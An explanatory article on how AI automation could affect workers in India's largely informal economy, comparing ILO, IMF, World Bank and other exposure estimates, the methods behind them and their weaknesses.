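# AI automation in economies where most workers are informal

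## What is informal work, and why does it change the question about AI and jobs?

Informal employment is work that, in law or in practice, lacks social insurance and job protection. It includes street vendors as well as office clerks whose employers keep them off the books. About two billion people worldwide work informally, according to Pension Policy International's *Statisticians adopt new standards on measuring informal employment*, an account of an October 2023 conference that revised the definitions. The usual estimate for India is about 90% of workers.

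Economists who study AI and jobs have mostly studied workers with a contract and a payslip rather than informal workers. They are concerned mainly with generative AI, which produces text, code, images or speech and so mainly affects office work. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, says in *AI for Inclusive Societal Development* that most reports on AI focus on white-collar professionals and give informal workers little attention. It places 46–48% of India's informal workers in farming and related work and another 15–17% in construction, where few people do office work. Generative AI can't lay bricks, but AI could still lower a bricklayer's income, for instance if office workers who lose their jobs stop paying for new houses. The usual ways of counting lost jobs would probably miss that loss of income.

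### Informal jobs and informal businesses

The informal sector consists of unregistered or very small private businesses, while informal employment is a category of jobs, some of which are in large registered companies. *Informal Work and How to Measure It* (2024), a working paper on the history of the definitions, describes how earlier international resolutions used these two terms and "informal economy" without fixing the boundaries between them. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which meets at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, unanimously adopted a new resolution in October 2023. People still confuse the terms. WIEGO, a research and advocacy network concerned with women in informal employment, lists the idea that informal employment exists only in the informal sector as a common misconception.

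Four Indian workers illustrate the difference between the informal sector and informal employment. The first is a woman who sells vegetables from a cart. She is an own-account worker, meaning a self-employed person with no regular employees. Her business is unregistered, so she belongs to the informal sector. Nobody pays into a pension or health scheme on her behalf, so her employment is informal too. Both terms apply in her case, which is probably why people confuse them.

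A day labourer is harder to classify. He is a casual worker, hired by the day or by the task. On Monday he may mix cement for a family extending its house, and on Tuesday for a registered construction company. His employer has changed from a household to a formal firm, but his employment is informal on both days because neither the family nor the company insures him or guarantees him more work.

Then there is a clerk who types invoices at a company that files its accounts and pays its taxes, but has never registered him for social insurance. He works in the formal sector and his employment is informal. Plenty of salaried Indians lack the same protections. In 2025, 58.2% of them had no written contract and 47.3% had no right to paid leave, as the Economic Times reported in *Unemployment rate falls to 3.1% in 2025; labour participation and wages improve*. Some 51.7% had none of the social security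 benefits that the government's survey asks about, such as a pension or health care. (Some of these people work for unregistered shops and workshops, so the percentages are not a count of clerks in registered firms.)

The delivery rider is harder to classify because he carries meals for a formal app company that treats him as a contractor. Statisticians call such a person a dependent contractor, meaning that he runs his own business on paper but relies on another firm for his work. The 2023 resolution, which WIEGO quotes, assigns an employee to the sector of the business he works for, but assigns a dependent contractor to a sector based on his own legal and administrative status. An unregistered rider therefore counts in the informal sector even though a large registered firm sends him every order.

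Whether the rider's job could become formal depends on the protection he gets. India's Code on Social Security, 2020, defines gig workers and platform workers and provides for a fund to cover them, according to the tax-advice site TaxGuru. But a job is still informal if the worker is entitled to protection on paper and doesn't get it in practice.

### How many Indian workers are informal

NITI Aayog puts the number of informal workers in India at 490 million and their share of the labour force at roughly 90%, crediting both figures to the ILO's *India Employment Report 2024*. The two figures do not fit the newest official count. The National Statistics Office, in its *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (2026), estimated that 616 million people aged 15 and over were in work during 2025. Of that total, 490 million is only about 80%, and 90% would be about 554 million.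 Part of the gap may arise because the 490 million figure comes from an earlier year, when fewer people were in work. The share of adults in work rose from 54.1% in 2022 to 57.4% in 2025.

The survey, known as the PLFS, is the main official source on Indian jobs, and its 2025 round reached 270,472 households. It sorts workers by how they earn a living. The numbers of people in the table are each group's share multiplied by the 616 million total.

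| Type of work | Share of workers | Approximate number | Men's average earnings | Women's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 56.2% | 346 million | ₹17,914 a month | ₹6,374 a month |
| Regular wage or salary | 23.6% | 145 million | ₹24,217 a month | ₹18,353 a month |
| Casual labour | 20.2% | 124 million | ₹455 a day | ₹315 a day |

Salaried work is even scarcer in rural areas. In July–September 2025, 15% of rural workers had salaried jobs, 62.8% were self-employed and 22.2% did casual labour, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Quarterly Bulletin*. The self-employed include people who help in a family business or on a family plot without pay. In an earlier official estimate cited by NITI Aayog, unpaid workers made up 18.3% of the workforce.

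The salaried share was 22.4% in 2024, but the increase since then may not mean that work is becoming more formal. The National Statistics Office redesigned its sample in January 2025 and warns that the results may not be strictly comparable with those of earlier years. Salaried workers can also lack protection, as the figures on contracts and leave show.

None of these three categories is "informal", so the informal share has to be calculated, and the result depends on the definition used. The familiar figure of 90% is easy to reproduce. Counting every self-employed and casual worker as informal gives 76.4% of the workforce. Adding salaried workers who have no social security raises the total to about 89%, while adding those who have no written contract instead raises it to about 90%. The weakness of this method is that it treats all self-employed people as informal, including a doctor with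 a registered clinic as well as a woman selling vegetables from a cart.

*How India Works Today* (SBI Research, 2026), a study by economists at the State Bank of India, reports lower figures from the same 2025 survey. They used individual records and checked for social security, a written contract and paid leave. Across the 18 states they list, the informal share of the workforce ranges from 62% in Haryana to 82% in Punjab, and only three states exceed 80%. Yet the study also repeats the usual national range of 80–90%. The economists do not explain whether a worker had to fail one test or all of them to count as informal, or how a self-employed person, who has no employer to grant paid leave, could pass. Either choice could change the result by many percentage points. Most Indian workers are informal by any of these counts, and "nine in ten" is one defensible estimate at the upper end.

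### From a lost job to a new one

Writers on AI and work use a few terms in specific senses. Exposure is a score for how far AI could technically do or assist an occupation's tasks, not a forecast of job losses. Automation is AI doing a task in place of a worker, while augmentation is AI making the worker more productive at the task. Displacement is the loss of work or earnings because a machine, or a business using one, now supplies what the worker used to supply. People who keep working but earn less for this reason are therefore also displaced.

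Standard analysis of job displacement assumes a sequence. A firm cuts a job that appears in its records. The worker becomes unemployed and draws unemployment insurance, a temporary income for insured workers that is financed by contributions. The worker retrains while the money lasts, and then another firm hires them. Each of the policies that governments usually propose for AI applies at some point in this sequence, so it depends on the worker reaching that point.

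Of the four workers, the clerk gets furthest through the sequence. He has an employer who can dismiss him, and he does work that generative AI can do. If his company buys software to write its invoices and lets him go, he has lost a job in the ordinary sense, and a household survey may well count him as unemployed. The company's payroll records will show no loss, though, because he was never in them. The sequence breaks down when he needs the benefit. Nobody has paid contributions for him, so he doesn't receive it and has to find income quickly, which leaves little time for a course.

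The rider can lose income without being dismissed. If fewer orders come in, or more riders compete for the same orders, he can keep the app open for longer and take home less. He still has work, so he is not unemployed. The company might also close his account, which is close to a dismissal, but then he has the same problem as the clerk. TaxGuru lists life and disability, health and old-age benefits under the new social security fund, but no income support for a rider who has lost his orders.

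A day labourer's job ends every evening. When demand falls, a contractor picks fewer men in the morning, and a labourer who used to get six days of work a week gets four. At the average male wage of ₹455 a day, his weekly income drops from ₹2,730 to ₹1,820. He loses a third of his earnings without becoming unemployed. Economists call this underemployment, which means that he has some work but less than he wants.

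The sequence never begins for the vegetable seller, because she has no job that anyone could cut. If the offices near her pitch employ fewer people, she sells fewer vegetables at lunchtime, but no employer, insurer or government office records the change.

The later steps look doubtful for all four. Retraining requires a training system that reaches ordinary workers, but according to the National Statistics Office, only 4.2% of Indians aged 15–59 have received or are receiving formal vocational or technical training. Rehiring requires a supply of protected jobs, but the survey shares imply that salaried workers with at least one social security benefit make up only about 11% of the workforce, or some 70 million people. Non-farm businesses with 20 or more workers employ 13.7% of the workforce, according to SBI Research. Most people in India who lose an income and manage to replace it will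 do so with informal work.

### Low unemployment where few can afford to be idle

India's unemployment rate was 3.1% in 2025, and 2.4% in rural areas. In a rich country, economists would take rates this low as a sign that almost everyone who wanted a job had one.

The way unemployment is measured explains part of this. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no work but is seeking it or available for it. For the headline annual rate, the National Statistics Office counts people as workers if they spent most of the previous 365 days in work. It also counts anyone else who worked for at least 30 days. A man who spent most of the year looking for a job and five weeks on building sites is therefore counted as employed, as is a dismissed clerk who goes home to work unpaid on the family farm.

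A shorter reference period gives higher unemployment rates. Among rural men in 2025, unemployment was 2.6% on the annual measure and 4.9% on the measure that covers only the previous seven days. The monthly figures in the news use the seven-day measure. *India's October Jobless Rate Falls to 4.9%, Below Poll Forecast* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the latest national rate, 4.9% for October 2026. Most of the difference between that rate and the 3.1% annual measure for 2025 comes from using a different reference period.

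The rest of the explanation is that looking for work full time means losing weeks of income, and a person with neither savings nor benefits has to take whatever work there is. If that is right, unemployment should be highest among people whose families can support them while they look, and the survey results fit this prediction. The rate is 6.5% among people with at least secondary education, about twice the national figure, and 13.6% among people aged 15–29 in cities. SBI Research estimates it at 0.78% for rural men aged 30 and over.

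The bank's economists argue that the unemployment rate for people over 30 is the better guide to the labour market, because many younger people are still studying. But students who are not looking for work are outside the labour force and do not count as unemployed, which weakens this argument. A long wait for a salaried job seems a likelier reason for the high rates among the young and educated, though these figures alone cannot prove it.

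The same study has better evidence that low unemployment can coexist with low pay. Chhattisgarh, in central India, has an unemployment rate of 2.3%, and SBI Research counts it among the states with stronger capacity to create jobs. Yet about 70% of its casual workers earn less than the legal minimum wage, the highest share in the country. Nationally, the share is about 25%, and women make up 45% of these underpaid workers but only a quarter of all casual workers. The economists compared 2025 wages with 2022 minimum rates, so the true shortfall is probably larger.

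Informality does not always bring low unemployment. Punjab has the highest share of informal workers in the bank's list, yet its unemployment rate is 5.3%, well above the national average, so other factors also affect unemployment. A rising rate is still bad news for the people it counts, but it counts only people without work who are looking for it. If generative AI raises unemployment in India, the increase will probably appear first among educated people in the cities, who do much of the country's office work and are more likely to have families that can support them while they search.

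## How do the standard forecasts count the jobs at risk?

Researchers who forecast the effect of AI on jobs usually score each occupation by how far AI could do its tasks, look up how many people work in it, and add up the workers in occupations that score above a cut-off. The ILO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank all count this way. Forecasts rarely start with people who have lost work. Published estimates of the share of the world's workers counted this way range from 3.3% (ILO) to about 40% (IMF), largely because the two organisations set different cut-offs.

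The forecasts don't take a worker's contract into account, so a clerk employed off the books gets the same score as a registered clerk doing the same work. The totals also include informal workers such as vegetable sellers and day labourers. The forecasts rate most informal workers as safe, because well over half of India's informal workers are in farming or construction.

### How the ILO scores an occupation

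The ILO built its current index with NASK, Poland's National Research Institute, and published it in 2025. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) explains how the index works and applies it to countries at every income level.

The index team started from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official classification of occupations. Polish occupations map onto ISCO-08, the international classification used in labour force surveys, so researchers can apply the results to other countries. The team surveyed 1,640 workers from all the major occupational groups on how far they thought generative AI could do such tasks. Experts then checked the ratings. Aix-Marseille University describes several rounds of Delphi-style discussion, in which experts give their answers, see their colleagues' answers and revise their own. Finally, the team used the results to build an AI assistant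 that predicts scores for the tasks listed under each ISCO-08 occupation.

The scores are therefore an AI model's predictions, guided by human opinion, of what AI could technically do. They are not based on observations of firms replacing workers. They also date from 2025, so some tasks that looked too hard for AI then may be easy for it now.

Gmyrek and colleagues chose the index partly because most other measures rely on American job descriptions. But Poland is also a high-income country, so the index's Polish descriptions may describe Indian office work little better than American ones do. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) found that the same job title can involve work less exposed to AI in a poor country.

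### Why the spread of task scores matters

The ILO sorts occupations into six classes using the average score of each occupation's tasks and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread around that average. Occupations whose tasks all score low are "not exposed". Those with a low average and a few tasks with moderate scores have "minimal exposure". The other four classes, called gradients, run from Gradient 1, where the average is fairly low and the scores vary greatly, to Gradient 4, where the average is highest and the scores vary little.

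Two invented occupations with five tasks each show the difference. A records clerk's tasks score 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75, with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.03. A teacher's tasks score 0.80, 0.70, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, with an average of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.28. AI could do much of the teacher's marking and lesson planning, but very little of her work with a restless class.

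The ILO researchers treat the clerk's pattern as a sign of automation risk because AI could do every part of his job, leaving little other work for him if his employer buys the software. The teacher's pattern suggests augmentation because she still has to be in the classroom, and with less marking to do she may teach better or take on more pupils. An earlier ILO index, from 2023, used the same reasoning but put the many jobs that fitted neither automation nor augmentation in a category called the "big unknown", which the gradients replaced.

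American data offer some support for this reading. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hampole and others, which found that demand for labour fell as the average exposure of workers' tasks increased, but rose when exposure varied more from task to task.

But an occupation with a wide spread of task scores can survive while some of its workers lose their jobs. Suppose AI saves each of ten accountants 30% of their time. Each still has work that only a person can do, but seven of them could now handle the firm's current work. The firm might find more clients and keep all ten, or it might let three go. That depends on how much more accounting customers want to buy at the new price, which task scores don't measure.

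### How the IMF adjusts for help from AI

The IMF's researchers start from a different score, which Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. It links 10 uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, with 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension. Each link has a rating from a crowdsourced survey. Oral comprehension, for example, rates 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. The sum of an ability's ten ratings is its exposure to AI, A. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of A over the 52 abilities:

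exposure = sum of (A × L × I) ÷ sum of (L × I)

Here L is how common the ability is in the occupation and I is how important it is. Both come from O*NET, a database of nearly 1,000 occupations that the US Department of Labor set up.

This score measures how much AI overlaps with a job, which leaves open whether AI would replace the worker or help her. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, therefore added a second score, θ (theta), for how far AI is likely to complement the worker. They took 11 working conditions from O*NET, plus the amount of training an occupation requires, and arranged them in six groups:

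- communication, such as face-to-face contact and public speaking
- responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health
- physical conditions, meaning outdoor work and closeness to other people
- criticality, such as the cost of a mistake
- routine, with higher scores for less automated and less structured work
- skills, measured by the education and training the job needs

Each group has a score out of 100, and θ is the average of the six divided by 100. The researchers then reduce the exposure score according to θ:

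adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − lowest θ))

The lowest θ is 0.31, for people who cut and trim materials by hand, so their exposure doesn't change. The highest is 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, whose exposure falls by 47%. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure in the original index. Suppose both score 0.80, with illustrative θ values of 0.70 for the lawyer and 0.40 for the telemarketer. The lawyer's adjusted exposure is then 0.80 × 0.61, or 0.49, and the telemarketer's is 0.80 × 0.91, or 0.73.

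The ILO and IMF researchers disagree about what protects a worker from automation. The ILO's index considers only whether a job includes tasks that AI can't do. Pizzinelli and colleagues at the IMF think this is too narrow, because people may refuse to hand a job to AI even when AI could do it, as with flying a plane, where a mistake could be disastrous. If software could do all of a pilot's tasks, the ILO's method would put pilots in the top class for automation, while the IMF's would still treat much of their exposure as AI helping them rather than replacing them.

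The IMF's argument is plausible for pilots and judges, but it depends on attitudes that can change. Pizzinelli and colleagues chose the working conditions by their own judgement. They acknowledge that AI may replace workers even in highly skilled and responsible jobs as it becomes more precise and people trust it more. If that happens, the adjustment will make such jobs look safer than they are.

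### What the IMF means by "high exposure"

For its national totals, the IMF team sorts occupations into simple groups instead of applying the formula. Occupations with above-median exposure count as "high exposure", and those with above-median θ count as "high complementarity". Workers in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity are most at risk. IMF training slides give clerical workers as the main example.

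On this definition, about 40% of workers worldwide and 60% of those in advanced economies are in high-exposure occupations, according to IMF (2024) slides. Because the cutoff is the median, about half of all occupations have high exposure by construction. If AI became twice as capable at everything, the ranking of occupations would stay the same and the IMF's worldwide figure would still be about 40%.

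Pizzinelli and colleagues saw this problem before the figure became famous. They wrote that the exposure index was "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the absolute number of exposed workers, and they used it only to compare countries and groups. It works reasonably well for such comparisons. The 60% figure means that workers in rich countries are concentrated in the more exposed half of occupations. In *Gen-AI*, an IMF discussion note, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) likewise expected advanced economies to experience the benefits and pitfalls of AI sooner than emerging markets.

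India had the lowest exposure of the six countries that Pizzinelli and colleagues studied. They put 26% of its workers in high-exposure occupations, made up of 14% with high complementarity and 12% with low complementarity. In Brazil, Colombia and South Africa, nearly 40% of workers were in high-exposure occupations, split about evenly between high and low complementarity. The share of workers with high exposure and low complementarity was 32% in Britain and 29.7% in the United States.

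India was the only country of the six where men were more exposed than women, at 28% against 24%, because so many Indian women work in farming or elementary jobs. Exposure was exceptionally low among the lowest-paid Indian workers and rose with earnings. These results come from the 2018–19 round of India's labour force survey, which recorded occupations in less detail than the other five countries' surveys.

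### From occupation scores to a national total

A country's own contribution to its total is usually just its mix of occupations. Take two invented countries in which every occupation has the same score:

| Occupation | Assumed effect of AI | Share of workers in Country A | Share of workers in Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | Automation | 15% | 3% |
| Teachers and managers | Augmentation | 25% | 12% |
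| Farmers and labourers | Little or none | 60% | 85% |

A forecast might put 15% of jobs at risk in Country A and 3% in Country B. A clerk faces the same risk in both countries, but clerks make up a smaller share of workers in Country B. If Country B is the size of India, with 600 million workers, and Country A has 30 million, then 18 million jobs are at risk in Country B and 4.5 million in Country A.

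The total can also rise without any change in AI. When the children of Country B's farmers take office jobs, they move from an occupation rated safe to one rated exposed. Governments generally want this shift, so a low exposure figure may partly reflect a shortage of good jobs.

Using one score per occupation in every country assumes that the job is much the same everywhere. Pizzinelli and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that the classification already captures some differences between countries. For example, a worker in a factory with hardly any machinery counts as a manufacturing labourer, not a machine operator. This defence is reasonable for factory work but less convincing for office clerks, who have the same job title whether they work with a computer or a paper ledger.

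### The ILO and World Bank figures

The ILO's 2025 index put about 25% of the world's workers in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3% in the highest exposure class, according to a summary written for a European Union website (Párraga Pérez, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*). The share with some exposure was 34% in high-income countries, 25% in upper-middle-income countries, 20% in lower-middle-income countries such as India, and 11% in low-income countries. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate a smaller gap, with about 32% in high-income countries and 15% in low-income countries.

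World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2026 edition of its World Development Report, separates jobs that generative AI could automate from those it could complement. The press release from the World Bank (2026) gives all four figures:

| Country group | Jobs at risk of automation | Jobs where AI could raise productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income | 4.5% | 16.2% |
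| High-income | 14.2% | 18.7% |

Low- and middle-income countries have 3.6 jobs that AI could improve for every job it could automate, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries. The ratio is higher because these countries have few clerks, and they have slightly fewer jobs that AI could improve than rich countries do. AI also can't improve a job if the worker has no internet connection, and Gmyrek and colleagues find that workers in jobs AI could improve lack one more often than workers in jobs it could automate. The ratio is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the World Bank's conclusion that AI's greatest promise for developing countries lies in making workers more productive.

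The World Bank's figures don't independently confirm the ILO's. The ILO calls the paper by Gmyrek and colleagues a joint background study for the World Development Report, and the World Bank adapted its exposure chart partly from that paper. If the scores for clerks are wrong, both organisations' totals are wrong in the same direction.

Their cut-offs appear to differ, however. The World Bank finds 4.5% of jobs at risk in poorer countries and 14.2% in richer ones, so its worldwide share must be above the 3.3% that the ILO places in its top class. The World Bank probably counts both Gradient 3 and Gradient 4 as "high exposure". That is defensible, because Gmyrek and colleagues describe Gradient 3 as having significant exposure and growing automation risks. A journalist could therefore quote either figure as the share of jobs at risk, and both would come from the same index.

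Different indices tend to rank occupations in a similar order. The World Bank compared several and found a correlation of 0.78 (1 would be perfect agreement) between the ILO–NASK scores and a version of the Felten index that covers only language models. This is good evidence that clerks are more exposed than bricklayers. But the number of jobs counted as at risk depends on how much exposure counts as risk, and the similar rankings don't show where to set that threshold.

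The scores also don't measure how much people use AI. The World Bank estimates that exposure is about three times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones, while internet users in high-income countries are 36 times more likely to use ChatGPT than those in low-income countries. It adds that the scores describe the tasks people do today, so they miss any new tasks and occupations that AI creates.

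### Why the estimates for India differ

Estimates for India range from 4% of jobs to 197 million jobs, or about 32% of the workforce. The table converts each estimate into a share of the 616 million people in work in 2025.

| Estimate | What it counts | Published figure | Share of all workers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, reported by Mathrubhumi | Probably jobs that generative AI could automate | 4% of jobs | 4% | 25 million |
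| Goldman Sachs, reported by Business Today | Non-farm jobs at risk of substitution | 8–12% of non-farm jobs | 5–7% | 29–43 million |
| IMF, by Pizzinelli and colleagues | Jobs with high exposure and low complementarity | 12% of workers | 12% | 74 million |
| Great Lakes Institute, reported by Pudhari News | Jobs involving routine work | 197 million jobs | 32% | 197 million |

The World Bank's figure became news in October 2026, when the bank launched its report in India. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language news outlet, reported in a headline that AI had already affected 4% of Indian jobs. That figure is so close to the 4.5% for all low- and middle-income countries that it almost certainly measures exposure to automation, which means the share of jobs that AI could do, whether or not anyone has lost one.

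The investment bank Goldman Sachs's estimate of the share of Indian jobs at risk appears to be about two to three times the World Bank's, mostly because it covers only non-farm workers. Business Today's *AI could boost India's productivity more than it cuts jobs* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs's economists left farming out. NITI Aayog's figures imply that roughly 42% of Indian workers farm, if nine in ten workers are informal and few formal workers farm. The remaining 58% is about 357 million people, and Goldman Sachs's 8–12% of them is 29–43 million, or 5–7% of the whole workforce. This assumes that generative AI could replace no farm jobs, which is probably close to the truth. The lower end of that 5–7% range is only slightly above the World Bank's estimate.

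Goldman Sachs also estimates that AI could do 9–17% of the tasks in non-farm work and would complement 42–48% of non-farm workers. The task range depends on how complex a task AI can handle, according to a Goldman Sachs economist quoted in Prokerala's *Nearly half of India's workforce could benefit from AI as productivity tool* (2026). Unlike the IMF's count, this task estimate rises as AI improves.

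The forecast says AI could do up to 17% of tasks but replace at most 12% of jobs because, as Business Today explains, the bank sees a risk of substitution only where AI could automate a significant portion of an occupation's tasks. In a hypothetical group of 100 non-farm workers, AI could do 60% of the work of ten clerks, 15% of the work of 45 other people, and none of the work of the remaining 45. It would then do the equivalent of 6 full-time jobs from the clerks' work and 6.75 from the others', or nearly 13% of all the work. Only the clerks would count as at risk of substitution, even though more than half of the lost work came from people whom the forecast describes as complemented. Whether those complemented workers all keep their jobs depends on demand, as it did for the accountants.

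A 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate, which is still cited, found that AI could automate 11–12% of full-time equivalent employment in India, against about 18% globally, Business Standard reported. The new range of 8–12% covers non-farm jobs at risk of substitution, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the risk has risen or fallen.

The IMF's 12% has the right denominator for a comparison with the World Bank's figure because it covers farmers and informal workers. It is three times as high mainly because the IMF uses a median cut-off, so any occupation in the more exposed half of the list can qualify, including some that the ILO's researchers would probably place in one of the lower gradients. I would not convert the 12% into a forecast of 74 million lost jobs, and its creators advised against such use.

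The Great Lakes Institute's figure of 197 million jobs is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. Pudhari News' *AI Impact on Jobs* (2026), a Marathi press report on research by Vidya Mahambare, Vivek Jadhav and Vishnu Venugopalan, says in its headline that AI automation endangers these jobs, but its summary describes them only as jobs that involve routine work. Clerks make up less than 5% of India's workforce, according to Pizzinelli and colleagues, so most of the 197 million workers must do something else. Many probably do repetitive manual work. Economists have long used routine work to study what earlier machines and computers replaced, and it may be a good guide to which jobs robots could do. But generative AI is strongest at different tasks, and it can't do manual work such as packing boxes or sewing shirts.

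The World Bank and Goldman Sachs estimates are the most useful for counting jobs that generative AI could largely take over, and together they suggest about 25–43 million in India. That is a small share of Indian workers but a much larger share of the jobs that informal workers hope to get. Only about 70 million salaried Indians have any social security benefit. Gmyrek and colleagues find that office occupations provide a disproportionate share of the good skilled jobs in poorer countries, so many of the exposed jobs are probably among those 70 million. If half of the World Bank's 25 million exposed jobs are among them, generative AI could do most of the work in about 18% of India's protected salaried jobs. Half is a guess, but even a quarter would give 9%, more than double the headline 4%.

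## Do the scores hold where the same job title means different work?

The estimate that generative AI could largely take over 25–43 million Indian jobs assumes that a clerk in Patna does much the same work as a clerk in Warsaw. That assumption matters a great deal, because national exposure figures come close to being a count of office workers. When Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, applied the ILO's scores to 141 countries without adjusting them for local conditions, the white-collar share of a country's workforce accounted for 91% of the variation in its average score. Office and knowledge work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. (The averages have their oddities. Burundi's is the lowest of all, and subsistence farmers contribute 69% of it, because each farmer's score is low but above zero and there are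 so many farmers.)

Gmyrek and colleagues applied the ILO index worldwide in their 2026 paper, where they also questioned the assumption that a job title means the same work everywhere. They estimated exposure for 135 countries, which have about 67% of the world's workers, and then made two corrections. They used household surveys to account for whether workers have internet access, and skills surveys from 46 countries to account for differences in what people with the same job title do. Both corrections widen the estimated gap in exposure between rich and poor countries.

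### Jobs that AI could improve if the worker were online

The access correction covers 49 countries, fewer than the main estimates do. These countries have 43% of the world's workers and don't include China. Where the surveys lacked usable data on internet access, as in India, Gmyrek and colleagues predicted it from each person's age, education and occupation and from national figures such as electricity supply. Their model was right in 83% of the cases they could check.

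The correction makes the most difference in the poorest countries. In Mali, 12% of workers have jobs exposed to AI, and 10% of those workers have internet access, so 1.2% of all workers (0.12 × 0.10) have both. In Switzerland and Singapore, about one in three workers have both.

In Mali, 1.2% of workers are online and have jobs that AI could improve, and nearly all of them seem to live in well-off households. Among workers in the richest fifth of households, 26% have jobs that AI could improve, and about 22% of those workers are online. That is 5.7% of the group, or roughly 1.1% of all Malian workers if a fifth of them live in such households.

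Shop assistants show the same gap within a single occupation. They make up 6.7% of workers in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, so the two countries look similar on an uncorrected index. Nearly all the Polish assistants have internet access, but only 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau do.

Across the 49 countries, 441.8 million jobs fall in the two lower gradients, where AI is more likely to assist a worker than to replace her. Of these, 66.9 million, or 15%, lack internet access. The true worldwide share is probably well above 15%, which would better fit the researchers' description of the situation in developing countries as "small buffer, big bottlenecks". Few low-income countries have usable data, and the test is lenient. It measures only whether a person or household is online, which can be true of a shop assistant who has never used a computer at work. *Buffer or Bottleneck* (Gmyrek, Winkler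 and Garganta, 2024), an earlier study of Latin America, looked at digital technology in the workplace and found that nearly half the jobs AI could improve went without it.

Workers in jobs that AI could automate are mostly online, even in poor countries. Among college graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% hold such jobs, and 72% of that group have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues infer that poor countries may experience the disruption before the benefits. The inference is reasonable, but workers' own internet access is an odd basis for it, because a company with one good internet connection can buy invoicing software whether or not its clerks have internet at home. If anything, this strengthens the researchers' case, because an employer can replace a worker with AI even if she is offline and can't use it herself.

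### Less analytical work under the same title

For the task correction, Gmyrek and colleagues combined two surveys that ask people what they do at work. Data for 31 middle- and high-income countries came from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), and data for 15 low- and middle-income countries came from the World Bank's STEP survey. Interviewers asked how often people read reports, supervise others, do physical work or face problems that need at least 30 minutes of thought.

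Workers in poorer countries use computers less, do less analytical and interpersonal work, and do more manual work. This is true even among occupations with the same level of exposure on the ILO index. For instance, the most exposed class includes clerical workers who handle paper documents and organise events, which a language model can't do for them.

To turn these differences into new scores, the researchers fitted an equation to occupations in all 46 countries:

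exposure = f₁(computer use) + f₂(routine manual) + f₃(non-routine analytical) + f₄(non-routine interpersonal) + error

Exposure here is the ILO score for a broad occupational group, and each f is a curve fitted to the data. The fitted equation gives every occupation in every country a score based only on its tasks, so clerks in Ghana and Japan can have different scores. The average of these scores, weighted by employment, gives a new national figure. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose.

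Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that standard scores overstate exposure in developing countries. But they did not sort occupations into new exposure classes, so their correction doesn't produce a new count of jobs at risk or a figure to replace India's 4%.

*Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* supports the direction of the correction, using the Felten index instead of the ILO's. Average exposure in the least developed countries was 0.5 standard deviations below the American average when each occupation had a single score. The gap grew to 0.8 when scores were based on the tasks people reported. Differences in tasks within occupations explained 78% of the variation between countries, far more than differences in the mix of occupations.

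According to the same paper, the overstatement is greatest for managers, professionals and technicians, whose work varies a lot with a country's income. Clerks had the highest exposure at every level of development. Since clerks make up much of the group that AI could automate, the World Bank's 4% for India probably needs less correction than the larger figures for jobs that AI could improve.

### How much weight the task correction can bear

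The weakest part of the correction is how Gmyrek and colleagues measured tasks in poorer countries. On average, 38% of STEP respondents didn't answer the questions about reading, but almost everyone answered those about computer use. So they estimated how computer use correlates with other tasks in the PIAAC countries, and used that relationship to predict the tasks of STEP workers. For the poorer countries, all four terms in the equation therefore come from answers about computer use. A trader who spends an hour each morning working out what to buy, at what price, and how much of it will spoil is doing analytical work, but if she doesn't use a computer, she will appear to do very little of it.

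Two findings give the result some support. Caunedo, Keller and Shin, who devised the method in 2023, compared its predictions with the answers people actually gave and found a strong correlation. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* used a wider set of task questions and still found a larger gap than the standard scores imply. However, the two papers rely on the same pair of surveys, so any flaws in those surveys would affect both.

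One shared problem is that the STEP interviews took place between 2012 and 2016, while some of the PIAAC data are from 2022–23. Average exposure rose in 12 of the 13 high-income countries with surveys from both periods, mainly because people did more computer work in the same kinds of occupation. If office work in Ghana and Sri Lanka has changed in a similar way, comparing their old data with recent data from rich countries exaggerates today's gap.

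The choice of people to interview probably has the opposite effect. STEP covered only towns and cities, where workers are more likely to use computers than in villages, so a national sample might have shown a larger gap. Both papers also excluded skilled farm workers from every country to keep the surveys comparable. This makes little difference to an estimate about clerks, but it is a serious omission from any national average, since these workers make up 35% of employment in India, according to Murugan and colleagues. India took part in neither survey, so any task correction for the country has to be extrapolated from other places.

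The best evidence against a large correction to the scores comes from Chile. Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America*, estimated how American workers' tasks relate to their exposure scores and applied the result to Chilean workers' answers. The predicted scores for each occupation were broadly similar in the two countries. This suggests that American scores may work well enough in Chile. But Chile is a high-income country where almost everyone is online, so the comparison is weak evidence about poorer, less connected places such as Patna.

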